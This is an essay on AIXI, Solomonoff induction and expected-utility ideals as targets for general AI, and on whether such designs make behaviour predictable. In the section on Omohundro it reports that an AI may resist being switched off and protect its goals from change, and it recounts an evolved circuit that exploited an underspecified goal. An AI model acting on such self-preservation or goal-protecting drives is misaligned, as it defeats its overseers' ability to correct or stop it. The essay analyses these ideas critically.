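# Ideal rationality as a design target for general AI, and whether it makes behaviour predictable

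## What an ideal of rationality specifies, and what predicting a system from it would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with roughly human ability across most intellectual work, as opposed to a program for one task such as chess or translation. Researchers disagree about how to build one. Some first define mathematically what a perfect reasoner would believe and do, ignoring how long the thinking would take, and only then look for programs that come close to this ideal. Such a definition is an ideal framework, and it leaves open how a machine could work out the answer. A computable approximation is a program that runs in finite time and is meant to come close to the framework.

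The mathematics is still in use at large laboratories. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, place machine intelligence on a continuum whose endpoint they call Universal AI, and they describe that endpoint as theoretically well understood. (Marcus Hutter, who devised the central model of Universal AI, is one of the fourteen authors.)

One attraction of building towards an ideal is safety. If a system follows a known rule, someone who knows the rule should be able to predict how the system will behave. How far this is true depends on how closely a real program follows the rule and on what counts as a prediction.

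### Belief and choice

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) defines an agent as a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from the whole history so far. For a chess program, the actions are its moves, the observations are the opponent's replies, and the reward comes at the end of the game. A thermostat would nearly meet this definition, which Hutter keeps minimal so that he can start without first settling what intelligence is.

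An agent usually does not know which environment it is in. On the Bayesian approach, as Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets it out, a reasoner begins with a prior, meaning a probability for each relevant hypothesis before any data come in, and revises it as data arrive. For a hypothesis $h$ and data $d$ the revision is

$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}.$$

In Bayesian updating, a hypothesis gains probability to the extent that it made the data likely. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and a reasoner gives the two-headed hypothesis a prior of 0.1. After four heads in a row, its probability rises to 0.64. A second reasoner who starts from 0.01 and updates correctly on the same four heads arrives at 0.14. Bayesian updating therefore determines how beliefs change but not where they begin. Neth calls the question of where to begin the problem of the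 priors.

Beliefs alone do not select an action. For that the ideal needs a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the usual rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,u(o).$$

The formula weights the utility of each possible outcome $o$ of the action $a$ by its probability. An agent that always took the best action by this measure, as if thinking took no time or computation, would have perfect rationality. The formula does not specify the utility $u$. In Hutter's setting, utility is the sum of future rewards, so whoever controls the rewards decides what the agent pursues.

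### Solomonoff's prior and the AIXI equation

Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer to the problem of the priors in 1964: treat hypotheses as computer programs and give more weight to the short ones. To measure length one has to fix a programming language, and in the theory a universal Turing machine $U$ plays that part. It is an idealised computer that can emulate any computable function. For a string of bits $b$, Neth gives the Solomonoff prior as

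$$\lambda_U(b)=\sum_{\rho\in D_{U,b}}2^{-\ell(\rho)}.$$

Here $\ell(\rho)$ is the length of the program $\rho$ in bits, and $D_{U,b}$ is the set of minimal programs that make $U$ print a string beginning with $b$. A program is minimal if no shorter opening part of it would already do this. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution to the sum, so a 10-bit program adds 1/1024. If we feed $U$ fair coin flips in place of a program, the chance that they spell out a particular $n$-bit program is $2^{-n}$, so $\lambda_U(b)$ is roughly the chance that a random program prints a string beginning with $b$. This is only approximate because the weights can fall short of a proper probability distribution and need normalising.

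The predicted probability that the next bit after a string $x$ is 1 is the weight of $x$ followed by 1, divided by the weight of $x$. Neth gives the example of a long run of zeros. In Python, a two-line program can print zeros forever, while a program that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones needs a counter and several more lines. Another zero therefore looks more likely when Python is the language used. Solomonoff induction makes this kind of prediction over all computable hypotheses at once.

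Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, adds choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as the combination of Solomonoff's theory of induction with Bayesian reinforcement learning, that is, with learning to act from rewards. With $a$ for actions, $e$ for percepts and $r$ for the reward inside each percept, the action in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

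The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, would return exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. Each such program is a complete hypothesis about the environment, with weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Since the percepts include everything that has already happened, any program that contradicts the past drops out. This is Bayesian updating in its simplest form, because a deterministic program gave the past a probability of either one or zero. The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the last cycle $m$, which Hutter calls the horizon when he counts it from the present. The alternating terms represent planning, with each "max" choosing the agent's best action and each "sum" averaging over the environment's possible responses. The "arg max" at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

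Hutter calls AIXI parameter-free, but it leaves two things open, one of which is the choice of universal Turing machine. Neth points out that on a "gruesome" machine, a string of zeros followed by ones has a shorter program than a string of zeros alone, so a Solomonoff predictor built on that machine expects a one after a run of zeros. Hutter treats the dependence on the machine as slight. That is hard to accept given the later results that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites, in which a badly chosen universal prior keeps AIXI from ever settling into optimal behaviour.

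The other is the horizon, for which Hutter himself gives an awkward example. An agent earns nothing while it works but may take $l$ days of rewarded holiday after $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. As the lifetime grows without limit, the best time to stop working gets later without limit, and an agent with an infinite horizon works for ever and collects nothing. Two agents that both maximise expected reward can thus behave in opposite ways from the first month on because they have different horizons, and the ideal of rationality does not specify which horizon to use.

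### Chess as rule, algorithm and program

People who argue about ideal designs can easily confuse three things: the ideal itself, an algorithm that would compute it given unlimited time, and a program that can run in practice. Chess illustrates the differences well, because Claude Shannon covered all three in the founding paper of computer chess.

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, notes that chess has no chance element after the draw for colours and hides nothing from either player. Every position is therefore a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw with correct play. The ideal, perfect play, means never giving away a win or a draw. As Shannon says, this three-way result is in practice only an existence theorem. It guarantees that each position has a value but gives no usable way to find it.

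An algorithm for optimal chess does exist. The fifty-move drawing rule ensures that every game ends, so the algorithm can list every possible sequence of moves, mark each final position as a win, loss or draw, and work backwards to find the best move. For this reason Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, a website that demonstrates AIXI and related agents, calls optimal chess trivial for anyone with infinite computing power. Shannon estimated how much computation the method would take. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives around a thousand possibilities, and a game of forty moves gives $10^{120}$. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move.

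A practical program therefore needs another method, and Shannon's is to stop the search early and estimate the value of the positions reached. His sample estimate counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, takes off half a point for each pawn weakness, adds a tenth for each available move, and then subtracts the opponent's total. He offers the half point and the tenth as rough guesses. A "type A" program follows every line to a fixed depth and plays the move with the best result, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply worst for the program. Searching three moves a side this way takes about a billion evaluations per move, or over a quarter of an hour at a speed Shannon thought very optimistic. A "type B" program follows only the more forceful lines and stops where the position is quiet.

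The program approximates the ideal, but its estimate of a position varies almost continuously, whereas the exact value can only be a win, a draw or a loss. For a perfect player, Shannon writes, "a smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one". His perfect players, Mr A and Mr B, look at the pieces, and either one of them resigns or they agree a draw before anyone has moved. If five moves all preserve a forced win, perfect play permits any of them, so even an observer who knew the ideal completely could not predict which one the player would choose. Hutter meets the same problem when several policies tie for best, and suggests taking the first in alphabetical order "for definiteness", a convention that a builder would have to add to the ideal.

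In some games, a system can compute the ideal move and play it every time. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, the rule is to write the pile sizes in binary, aligned in columns, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the only winning move is to take two matches from the pile of 3, which anyone can work out on paper. Westinghouse built a machine that played Nim perfectly. For that machine, the ideal, the algorithm and the running program coincide, so an onlooker who knows the rule can predict its move.

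AIXI lies at the other extreme. Chess at least has an algorithm in the middle, hopelessly slow but correct, and AIXI has none: Yudkowsky (2015) observes that running it would take a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell of any program whether it will ever stop. Every program that somebody actually builds in its image must leave something out. (Some theorists would rather change the ideal, and ask for bounded optimality, the best program that a given machine can run.)

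### One decision, computed twice

A toy case shows how leaving something out can change a choice. Suppose two hypotheses remain that fit everything the agent has seen, the first with a program of 3 bits and the second with a program of 5 bits. Their raw weights are $2^{-3}=1/8$ and $2^{-5}=1/32$, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to sum to one. The agent must choose between act A, which yields 1 if the first hypothesis is true, and act B, which yields 5 if the second is true. Each act yields nothing otherwise.

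| | Weight | Act A pays | Act B pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hypothesis (3 bits) | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Second hypothesis (5 bits) | 0.2 | 0 | 5 |
| Expected utility with both hypotheses | | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Expected utility with programs of up to 4 bits | | 1.0 | 0 |

The ideal prescribes B. An approximation that searches only programs of up to 4 bits never finds the second hypothesis, so it gives the first a weight of one and picks A. The ideal and the approximation both calculate correctly and maximise expected utility over the hypotheses they have. Such a cut-off also appears in AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, which Yudkowsky describes as considering only hypotheses below a length $l$ that a machine can compute within a time $t$.

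More data does not necessarily repair the damage. Suppose the two programs give probabilities rather than certainties, and the agent observes something that had a probability of one half under the first hypothesis and one under the second. The full version updates its weights to 2/3 and 1/3 and prefers B by a wider margin. The shortened version has no other hypothesis to give weight to, so it stays with A.

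The choice also depends on the programming language. B is the better choice whenever the second hypothesis has a weight above 1/6. On another universal Turing machine, that hypothesis's program might take 6 bits instead of 5. Its weight would then fall to 1/9, B would be worth 0.56 and A 0.89, and the ideal would prescribe A. Someone who knew only that the system was a Bayesian that preferred simple hypotheses could not predict which act it would choose, even if it met the ideal perfectly.

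### Action, outcome and property

A system can be predictable in at least three ways. We might be able to predict its exact actions, the outcome those actions will bring about, or a property, meaning a condition that will hold at every step whatever else happens.

In chess, predicting an action means naming the move. Shannon's basic machine always makes the same move in the same position, and he remarks that its designer could in principle calculate every one. In practice the calculation would take far too long, and if both had equal time to decide, the machine might well play better than its designer. Shannon treats predictable moves as a defect and recommends letting the machine choose at random among moves of nearly equal value, since otherwise an opponent who had won once could keep winning by repeating the same game.

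*Unpredictability of AI* (2019) defines unpredictability at this grade, as the inability to foresee precisely and consistently the specific actions of an intelligent system even when one knows its final goals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats a short proof that a superintelligence must be unpredictable in this way: a person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof ignores how much time and what tools the person has. Shannon's designer, given enough years and paper, can predict the moves of a player that beats him. This leaves a weaker claim about people who must predict at the system's own pace and with less computing power. *On Controllability of AI* allows that even then statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

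The outcome of a system's actions can be easier to predict than the actions themselves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have predicted how it would answer a particular attack on its king. If they had been able to supply a good move for every position themselves, the program would have been no stronger than they were. They were still justifiably confident that its moves would tend to steer the game towards a win. Knowing the program's aim helps to predict this outcome, but the confidence also depends on the program being good at chess, which a statement of its aim cannot establish. Shannon's type A program has the same aim as Deep Blue, and he expected it to play weakly.

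An example of a property in chess is that the program never makes an illegal move. Shannon's program lists the candidate moves, tries each one out, and discards any that would leave its own king in check. Someone who has checked that routine knows that the property holds in every game, against any opponent. This guarantee does not depend on the ideal of perfect play. Shannon attached the same routine to a random choice of move, and the resulting player followed the rules but generally lost to him in four or five moves.

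In Hutter's chess example, by contrast, the agent receives a reward for winning a game without an illegal move, so it has a reason to avoid illegal moves but no routine that excludes them. If the designer writes the rules into the agent's probabilities, legal play follows from maximising reward. A universal agent has to learn the rules first, so a prediction of legal play depends on how well it has learned them.

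*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) formally defines two kinds of predictability that come close to two of these grades. An outside observer watches a system act and considers every internal model of the world compatible with its behaviour. The system is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is worse than some alternative under all of those models. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. Strong predictability therefore amounts to predicting the action. Weak predictability resembles predicting a property, except that it concerns a single situation, while a property has to hold in all of them. The paper adds that weak predictability is already an important safety guarantee when the decisions the observer can rule out are the unsafe ones.

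The toy case above can show the difference if we add an act C that gives a utility of 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second. The full version picks B and the shortened version picks A, so an observer who does not know the cut-off cannot predict the action. Neither version picks C, because A gives more utility under the first hypothesis and no less under the second. If the first hypothesis has no weight, B is better than both. An observer could therefore rule out C without knowing the prior, the universal Turing machine or the cut-off, provided that the program maximises expected utility over the hypotheses it keeps.

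## Why designers of general AI took an ideal as their target

Several designers have expected or wanted real programs to come close to maximising expected utility, and predictability was only one of their reasons. Solomonoff and Hutter wanted a standard for judging practical methods. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, and later Yudkowsky thought people should learn how to solve a problem in principle before trying to solve it fast. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was working on self-improving software, argued that such software would come to maximise expected utility whatever its initial design.

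### A standard for practical methods

No program can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff concedes that this has sharply limited the use of his method in machine learning, but he maintains that it places no limit at all on practical prediction. Part of his claim is easy to check, because if two programs both reproduce the data, anyone can compare their weights from their lengths without summing over all programs. But nobody can work out in general whether a shorter program, not yet found, would outweigh them both. The standard is also partly a matter of choice, and in *Algorithmic Probability* Solomonoff lists subjectivity among the method's properties, along with completeness and incomputability.

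Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar case for agents. He thinks the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence has held up progress, and he compares the situation to mathematics after Russell's paradox, which mathematicians resolved by agreeing on formal axioms for sets. He offers AIXI as the missing definition and calls it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, though more a definition than an algorithm. Designers could then start from AIXI and simplify it, as chess programmers did when they cut the full search of the game down to something a machine could run. Hutter also thinks researchers can regard existing AI methods as approximations of AIXI, much as physicists regard limited theories as approximations of a more fundamental one. He calls AIXI a "gold standard" that practical general-purpose programs should aim for.

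It is much easier to describe a method as an approximation of AIXI than to derive it from AIXI. Every program that acts for rewards falls short of AIXI, so the description doesn't distinguish one from another unless someone can measure the shortfall. Hutter has one practical gauge, a contest for compressing text from Wikipedia. The ideal is the text's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. An entrant who produces a smaller file, counting the program that unpacks it, has come closer to that length. But nobody can compute the length, so the contest can rank entrants without showing how far they are from it.

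Genewein and colleagues still use AIXI as a standard in 2026, in the form of an upper bound. They take their measure of intelligence from Hutter and Shane Legg, another of the authors. The Legg-Hutter score of a policy $\pi$ is its average performance over all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $\mu$ is an environment together with its rewards, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for it, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the policy can expect there, scaled to lie between zero and one. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Human-level AGI scores lower, and artificial superintelligence falls between the two. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They use the score to make sense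 of the idea that a system can become more and more intelligent, and to show that there is a limit, but they say they don't mean it literally.

The bound applies to average performance across tasks, not to each task, so a specialised method such as a large neural network may do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is certain to do better only when the set of tasks is broad enough. Because AIXI is a learning algorithm, a fair comparison with a trained language model would first give AIXI the same training data.

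A system's score is a weighted average of its rewards across tasks, so agents with the same score can succeed at different tasks. This limits how much someone could predict about a system from its score. For example, if two tasks have programs of 3 and 5 bits, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns a quarter of the possible reward on the simpler task and nothing on the other scores 1/32. So does an agent that earns nothing on the simpler task and all the possible reward on the other. This ambiguity disappears at the maximum score, apart from ties, but no real system reaches it.

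The standard has been less useful as a guide to building AI. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that modern AI has arguably not been driven mainly by the theory of AIXI, and they compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not enough on its own for an engineer to build a combustion engine. They do see a connection with current practice, because training language models to predict enormous amounts of text can be viewed as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression, to which the AIXI recipe would add explicit planning. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. This explanation also came after other people had already found that the methods worked.

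### Solving the problem in principle first

McCarthy distinguished epistemological adequacy, a program's ability to solve a problem in principle, from heuristic adequacy, its ability to solve it in practice. Russell and Subramanian report in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that he wanted the young field to concentrate on the first, and they think he was probably right at that stage. So researchers designed programs with calculative rationality, meaning that they eventually return the choice that was right when they began to deliberate. The researchers then looked for shortcuts that would make the programs fast enough to use.

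Yudkowsky defends this order of work, which he calls unbounded analysis. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment researchers, defines it as working out the behaviour of a program that would need an unphysically large computer to run. The central argument is that if you cannot solve a problem even with infinite computing power, you certainly cannot solve it with less.

The entry's main example is an 1836 essay by Edgar Allan Poe about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe correctly argued that a person must be hidden inside, but he also claimed to show that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess opponent is free to choose, so no fixed arrangement of gears could determine what comes next. Poe had not thought of a search tree, which contains an answer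 to every choice the opponent might make. Shannon described the tree in 1950, but Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov took another 47 years and several new ideas. One of these was alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the result.

The argument is logically correct. Any program that works on a real computer would also work on an infinite one, so a problem is never harder with unlimited computing power than with limited computing power. But nobody has to solve the unlimited version first. An engineer might stumble on a program that works, or train one, without being able to say what ideal it approximates, and Genewein and colleagues think people may build superintelligence before the theory is in place. The entry's stronger point is that someone who cannot state a program that would work even in principle is in some sense confused about what the work consists of. This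 gives designers a reason to care about the ideal if they want to know why a system behaves as it does, even if it gives them none when they only want the system to perform well.

The entry describes three things that can go wrong. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes that a test would expose are more likely to survive. Results about unrealistic agents may not carry over to real ones. A theorist can also write down a symbol for something without knowing how to compute it. The entry's example is a philosopher who analyses chess in terms of "the ideal goodness" of each move, and who doesn't realise he has specified nothing until he has to program the part that determines that goodness.

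Sometimes the simplification removes the puzzle itself. Suppose a theorist wants to understand how an agent could trust a more capable successor it is about to build. If he assumes that the agent can simulate the successor exactly, the problem disappears, because the agent can look at what the successor would do. But an agent that can do this has to be larger than its successor, so the model no longer covers the case he cared about. The entry's advice is to add the missing part back as a requirement, which here means that the agent must be able to approve the successor without knowing its exact actions.

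In another kind of failure, a theorist collects the difficulty into a leftover term. AIXI is a complete specification only while a perfect barrier separates the agent from its environment, with nothing but percepts and actions passing through. A real robot can drop an anvil on its own head. One could add a term to the formula for "the expected utility of all effects on the agent's own hardware", but unless one also explains how to calculate it, there is no longer a program that would run even on an infinite computer. (Genewein and colleagues credit *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* with a recent extension of the theory that does place the agent inside its environment.)

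Russell and Subramanian raise a worry that would remain even if the theorist made none of these mistakes. A calculatively rational chess program chooses the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. They believe that such designs may be poor starting points for finding the best program that a real machine can run, though they say this is unproven. They also suspect that the field might never have taken this approach if it had known at the start how many problems are intractable.

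A delivery round shows what Russell and Subramanian might have in mind when they doubt that an ideal solution is a good starting point. If a van has 20 stops to make, a program that checks every possible order has about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders to check, which takes 77,000 years at a million a second. Another program always drives to the nearest unvisited stop. It looks up only 210 distances and usually gives a passable route. Stopping the exhaustive program after an hour and taking the best route so far would not lead anyone to this rule. In chess, by contrast, the programs that later won were developed from Shannon's exhaustive search. So an ideal solution can be a good or bad starting point depending on the problem, and neither McCarthy's advice nor Russell and Subramanian's doubt settles which it is for general intelligence.

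### Omohundro's argument from waste

Both of these arguments are advice that designers can ignore. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, instead predicts that self-improvement will make systems converge on a single architecture, the rational agent of economic theory. This is his answer to whether their behaviour will be predictable after many generations of changes. In a talk on the paper, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he grants that one would at first expect it to be unpredictable, since a person who understands today's version of a system may not understand the version it turns itself into.

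His reasoning starts from resources. Whatever a system is trying to do, it needs space, time, matter and usable energy. Omohundro calls anything that burns these up with no benefit from the system's own point of view a vulnerability. His simplest example is an agent that would rather be in San Francisco than in Palo Alto, rather in Berkeley than in San Francisco, and rather in Palo Alto than in Berkeley. If we suppose that it will pay a dollar each time to get to the place it prefers, the result is what philosophers call a money pump:

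1. The agent starts in Palo Alto with $100. It prefers San Francisco and pays $1 to go there.
2. In San Francisco it prefers Berkeley and pays $1 to go there.
3. In Berkeley it prefers Palo Alto and pays $1 to go back.

The agent is now back in Palo Alto with $97, and it has the same reason to leave as before. After 33 rounds it has one dollar left, which it spends on a last trip to San Francisco. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give San Francisco a higher number than Palo Alto, Berkeley a higher number than San Francisco, and Palo Alto a higher number than Berkeley. The number for Palo Alto would then be higher than itself.

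An agent can also lose money because of its beliefs. An agent that gives each horse in a two-horse race a 0.6 chance of winning will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the first horse wins, and 60 cents for the same ticket on the second. It has then spent $1.20 and will get back $1 whichever horse wins. Omohundro calls these Dutch bets, and he states as a general theorem that a system with none of the vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, with a utility function and a set of probabilities.

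Omohundro argues that a self-improving system would get rid of its vulnerabilities because it can look ahead, find situations in which it would waste resources, and change itself before it meets them. Evolution, by contrast, removes only the mistakes that do harm in situations that actually arise. He gives the example of a bird that took its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Evolution would correct this behaviour if shiny bumpers were common enough.

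From this, Omohundro derives four drives that almost any such system would have: to use resources efficiently, to preserve itself, to acquire more resources, and to find new ways of reaching its goals. For example, he argues that a chess program may try to avoid being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. These drives are predictions about outcomes rather than properties in the strict sense, since Omohundro allows that a system will act against a drive if its goals explicitly reward doing so. A later abstract on his company's site, Self-Aware Systems (2007), similarly predicts that almost all systwill protect their utility functions from change, but it also discusses exceptional systems that will want to change them.

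### What the money pumps establish

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) separates Omohundro's argument into two steps. The first is a representation theorem, which shows that any agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will act as if it maximised expected utility. Because the theorem includes nothing about losing money, the second step requires a separate argument for each axiom that an agent who violates it will accept trades leading to a guaranteed loss.

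| Axiom | What it requires | Is there a money pump against violations? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Yes |
| Independence | Preferring A to B means preferring any chance of A to the same chance of B, if the alternative is the same in both cases | Yes |
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Disputed |
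| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse | No |

Nobody has produced a money pump for continuity. The nearest thing is an agent that will always pay a penny to avoid a risk of some catastrophe, however small the risk. The agent reduces its risk with each penny, so the loss is not certain, though the behaviour may look foolish. Bales thinks a well-designed system might behave this way, for instance if it assigned infinite disvalue to infinite suffering. He considers dropping the continuity axiom, though the resulting model may constrain behaviour too little to be useful, and is more inclined to keep it as a simplifying assumption.

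The dispute over completeness is more damaging if the critics are right. One post that makes their case is "There are no coherence theorems", which Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* lists under the names Dan H and Elliott Thornley. For some pairs of options, an agent with incomplete preferences neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. For example, it might be unable to rank a week in the mountains against a week by the sea, even if $10 is added to the mountain trip. (If it were indifferent, the $10 would make it prefer the mountains.) Suppose it holds a ticket for the mountains plus $10. It may swap this for the sea, since it does not consider the sea worse, and then swap the sea for the mountains without the $10 for the same reason, which leaves it $10 poorer with nothing in return.

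But the agent can avoid the loss without completing its preferences. It only has to remember the options it has turned down and refuse anything it considers worse than one of them. Once it has turned down the mountains with $10, it will refuse the mountains without the $10. It therefore never completes the loop, though it still cannot rank the mountains against the sea.

Bales notes that Thornley (2023) denies that any money pump for completeness works against AGI. Bales replies that they are asking different questions. Thornley asks whether an AGI would really decide by maximising expected utility, while Bales wants a model of how it would behave. He suspects that the money pump does work for that purpose, but he does not argue the point in detail. The agent with the memory is still hard to predict, because even an observer who knows its preferences perfectly also has to know its past. If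 it has been offered only the sea and the plain mountain trip, it may take either, but if it has previously given up the mountains plus $10, it has to stay with the sea.

One could restore a utility function by letting it range over whole histories instead of outcomes, but this raises a different objection. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, starts from the usual claim that anyone who departs from the theory is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some alternative is never worse and sometimes certainly better. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his 2018 argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is directed at a goal. It follows that a system can maximise some utility function without having goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about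 the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that the first premise holds because a utility function could rate the exact history that occurred above every other.

Suppose the agent driving around San Francisco Bay assigns a utility of one to the history in which it circles until its money is gone, and zero to all others. Each dollar is then well spent, and the agent has no vulnerability. Omohundro's definition excludes this behaviour only if we already know what counts as a benefit from the system's point of view. If we assume, for example, that the agent cares about where it ends up and how much money it has left, the money pump argument works again, but much of the prediction then comes from that assumption.

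Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answers that the coherence arguments may still discourage behaviour that they permit. This force need not be very strong. Bales doubts that it would make a system fully coherent, because immunity to money pumps has drawbacks and its benefits are smaller than they look. Being immune to a trade is no benefit if no one will ever offer it. Swindlers mostly rely on lies and superior knowledge, and coherent preferences don't protect against either. The effort spent on making preferences coherent could instead have gone into learning more about the stock market. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce a cycle even when every member's own preferences are coherent. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, the board will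 vote for X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

Self-improvement may not remove a cycle either. Suppose the agent in Palo Alto prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and designs a successor that keeps only the first two preferences. To be transitive, the successor must prefer Berkeley to Palo Alto, and it will pay a dollar to be there instead. If the original agent cares where its successor ends up, it will think the successor is paying for the worse of the two places. Bales gives this as one reason why a system might leave its own inconsistencies alone. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, challenges the more basic premise that AI systems would want to improve themselves.

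Bales is left with the weaker claim that competition and training will push systems closer to expected utility maximisation than they would otherwise have been, mostly in situations they are likely to meet and where someone might actually exploit them. Researchers can look for this push in trained models. Even a strong push would not determine which goals the utility function contains, as Omohundro's examples illustrate. A system that seeks wealth and a system that seeks world peace can both be free of every vulnerability, and Omohundro expects them to spend their resources on entirely different things. Bales suggests that, at least sometimes, working out what goals an AGI is likely to have will matter more than a formal model of how it decides.

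## The argument that a principled design can be predicted, and its critics

Omohundro expected self-improving systems to approach expected-utility maximisation whether or not anyone intended it. A designer who builds to that ideal on purpose can better predict the result, because she chooses both the goals and the rule for pursuing them. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, begins his plan for a benevolent AI by imagining perfect software. It would take twenty lines of code and run on an unreliable old computer, and its designers would know it was perfectly reliable for reasons they could easily explain to non-programmers. Most of this wish list is a joke, but the reliability requirement became a serious aim of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where he works.

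### The premises

Put together, the writings of Yudkowsky and his colleagues contain an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. The designers understand the system's top-level reasoning, meaning the rules by which it forms beliefs and chooses actions, and they know why the actual program follows those rules.
2. They have stated its goals explicitly, and the goals stay the same while the system learns and rewrites itself.
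3. The system is competent enough that its actions usually achieve its goals.
4. So the designers can predict that it will bring about what the goals describe, even in situations nobody thought of in advance.

The argument's conclusion is about outcomes, and Yudkowsky gives an example of why a designer might not want to fix the actions as well. On an imaginary planet, two political parties both want as few road accidents as possible and disagree only about which side of the road is safer to drive on. A well-designed traffic controller sends the cars to whichever side is in fact safer. Someone who knows the controller's goal but hasn't seen the accident figures can predict that there will be few accidents, but not which side the cars will use.

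He also asks for a "truly perfect" Friendly AI, which would do the right thing even if every one of its programmers had the wrong idea of what that was. This is in tension with the argument, because the system would depart from the programmers' specification wherever it was mistaken, and they could not use it to predict the system's behaviour in those cases.

In support of the first premise, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call for a precise statement of the problem the system should solve and an explanation of why the practical program will solve it. Their paper, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, is MIRI's research agenda. The explanation requires a practical design, but the problem can be stated before one exists. They compare this statement to Shannon's game tree, which didn't provide a usable chess program but made it possible to explain why a chess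 heuristic deserves trust. They call this research highly reliable agent design.

Their agenda also shows that the ideal is incomplete. Calculating expected utility requires knowing what would happen if the agent took each action, and Soares and Fallenstein point out that nobody has a satisfactory general account of these counterfactuals. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent holds the copy's move fixed, it always gets more by defecting (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so it defects. If it takes into account that the copy must make the same move, the only possible results are 3 each and 1 each, so it cooperates. The agent maximises expected utility under either calculation, so a designer who knows only that it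 maximises expected utility can't predict its move.

Testing a system in simulation can fail to reveal how it will behave in the real world. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the features that seemed relevant would have left out those computers, so it would not have revealed this solution. The algorithm was competent enough to produce a signal, but the description of its goal was flawed because it did not specify where the signal should come from.

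The case for the second premise comes from a conversation about strategy that MIRI (2014) published as a transcript. In it, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, answered three sceptics: Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Yudkowsky worries more about errors in a system's goals than about errors in its beliefs. If a system starts to believe that things fall upwards, its predictions fail, and its working parts can detect the error. If a tenth of its utility function changes, no observation will contradict the new values, and the system cannot use the other nine tenths to detect the error.

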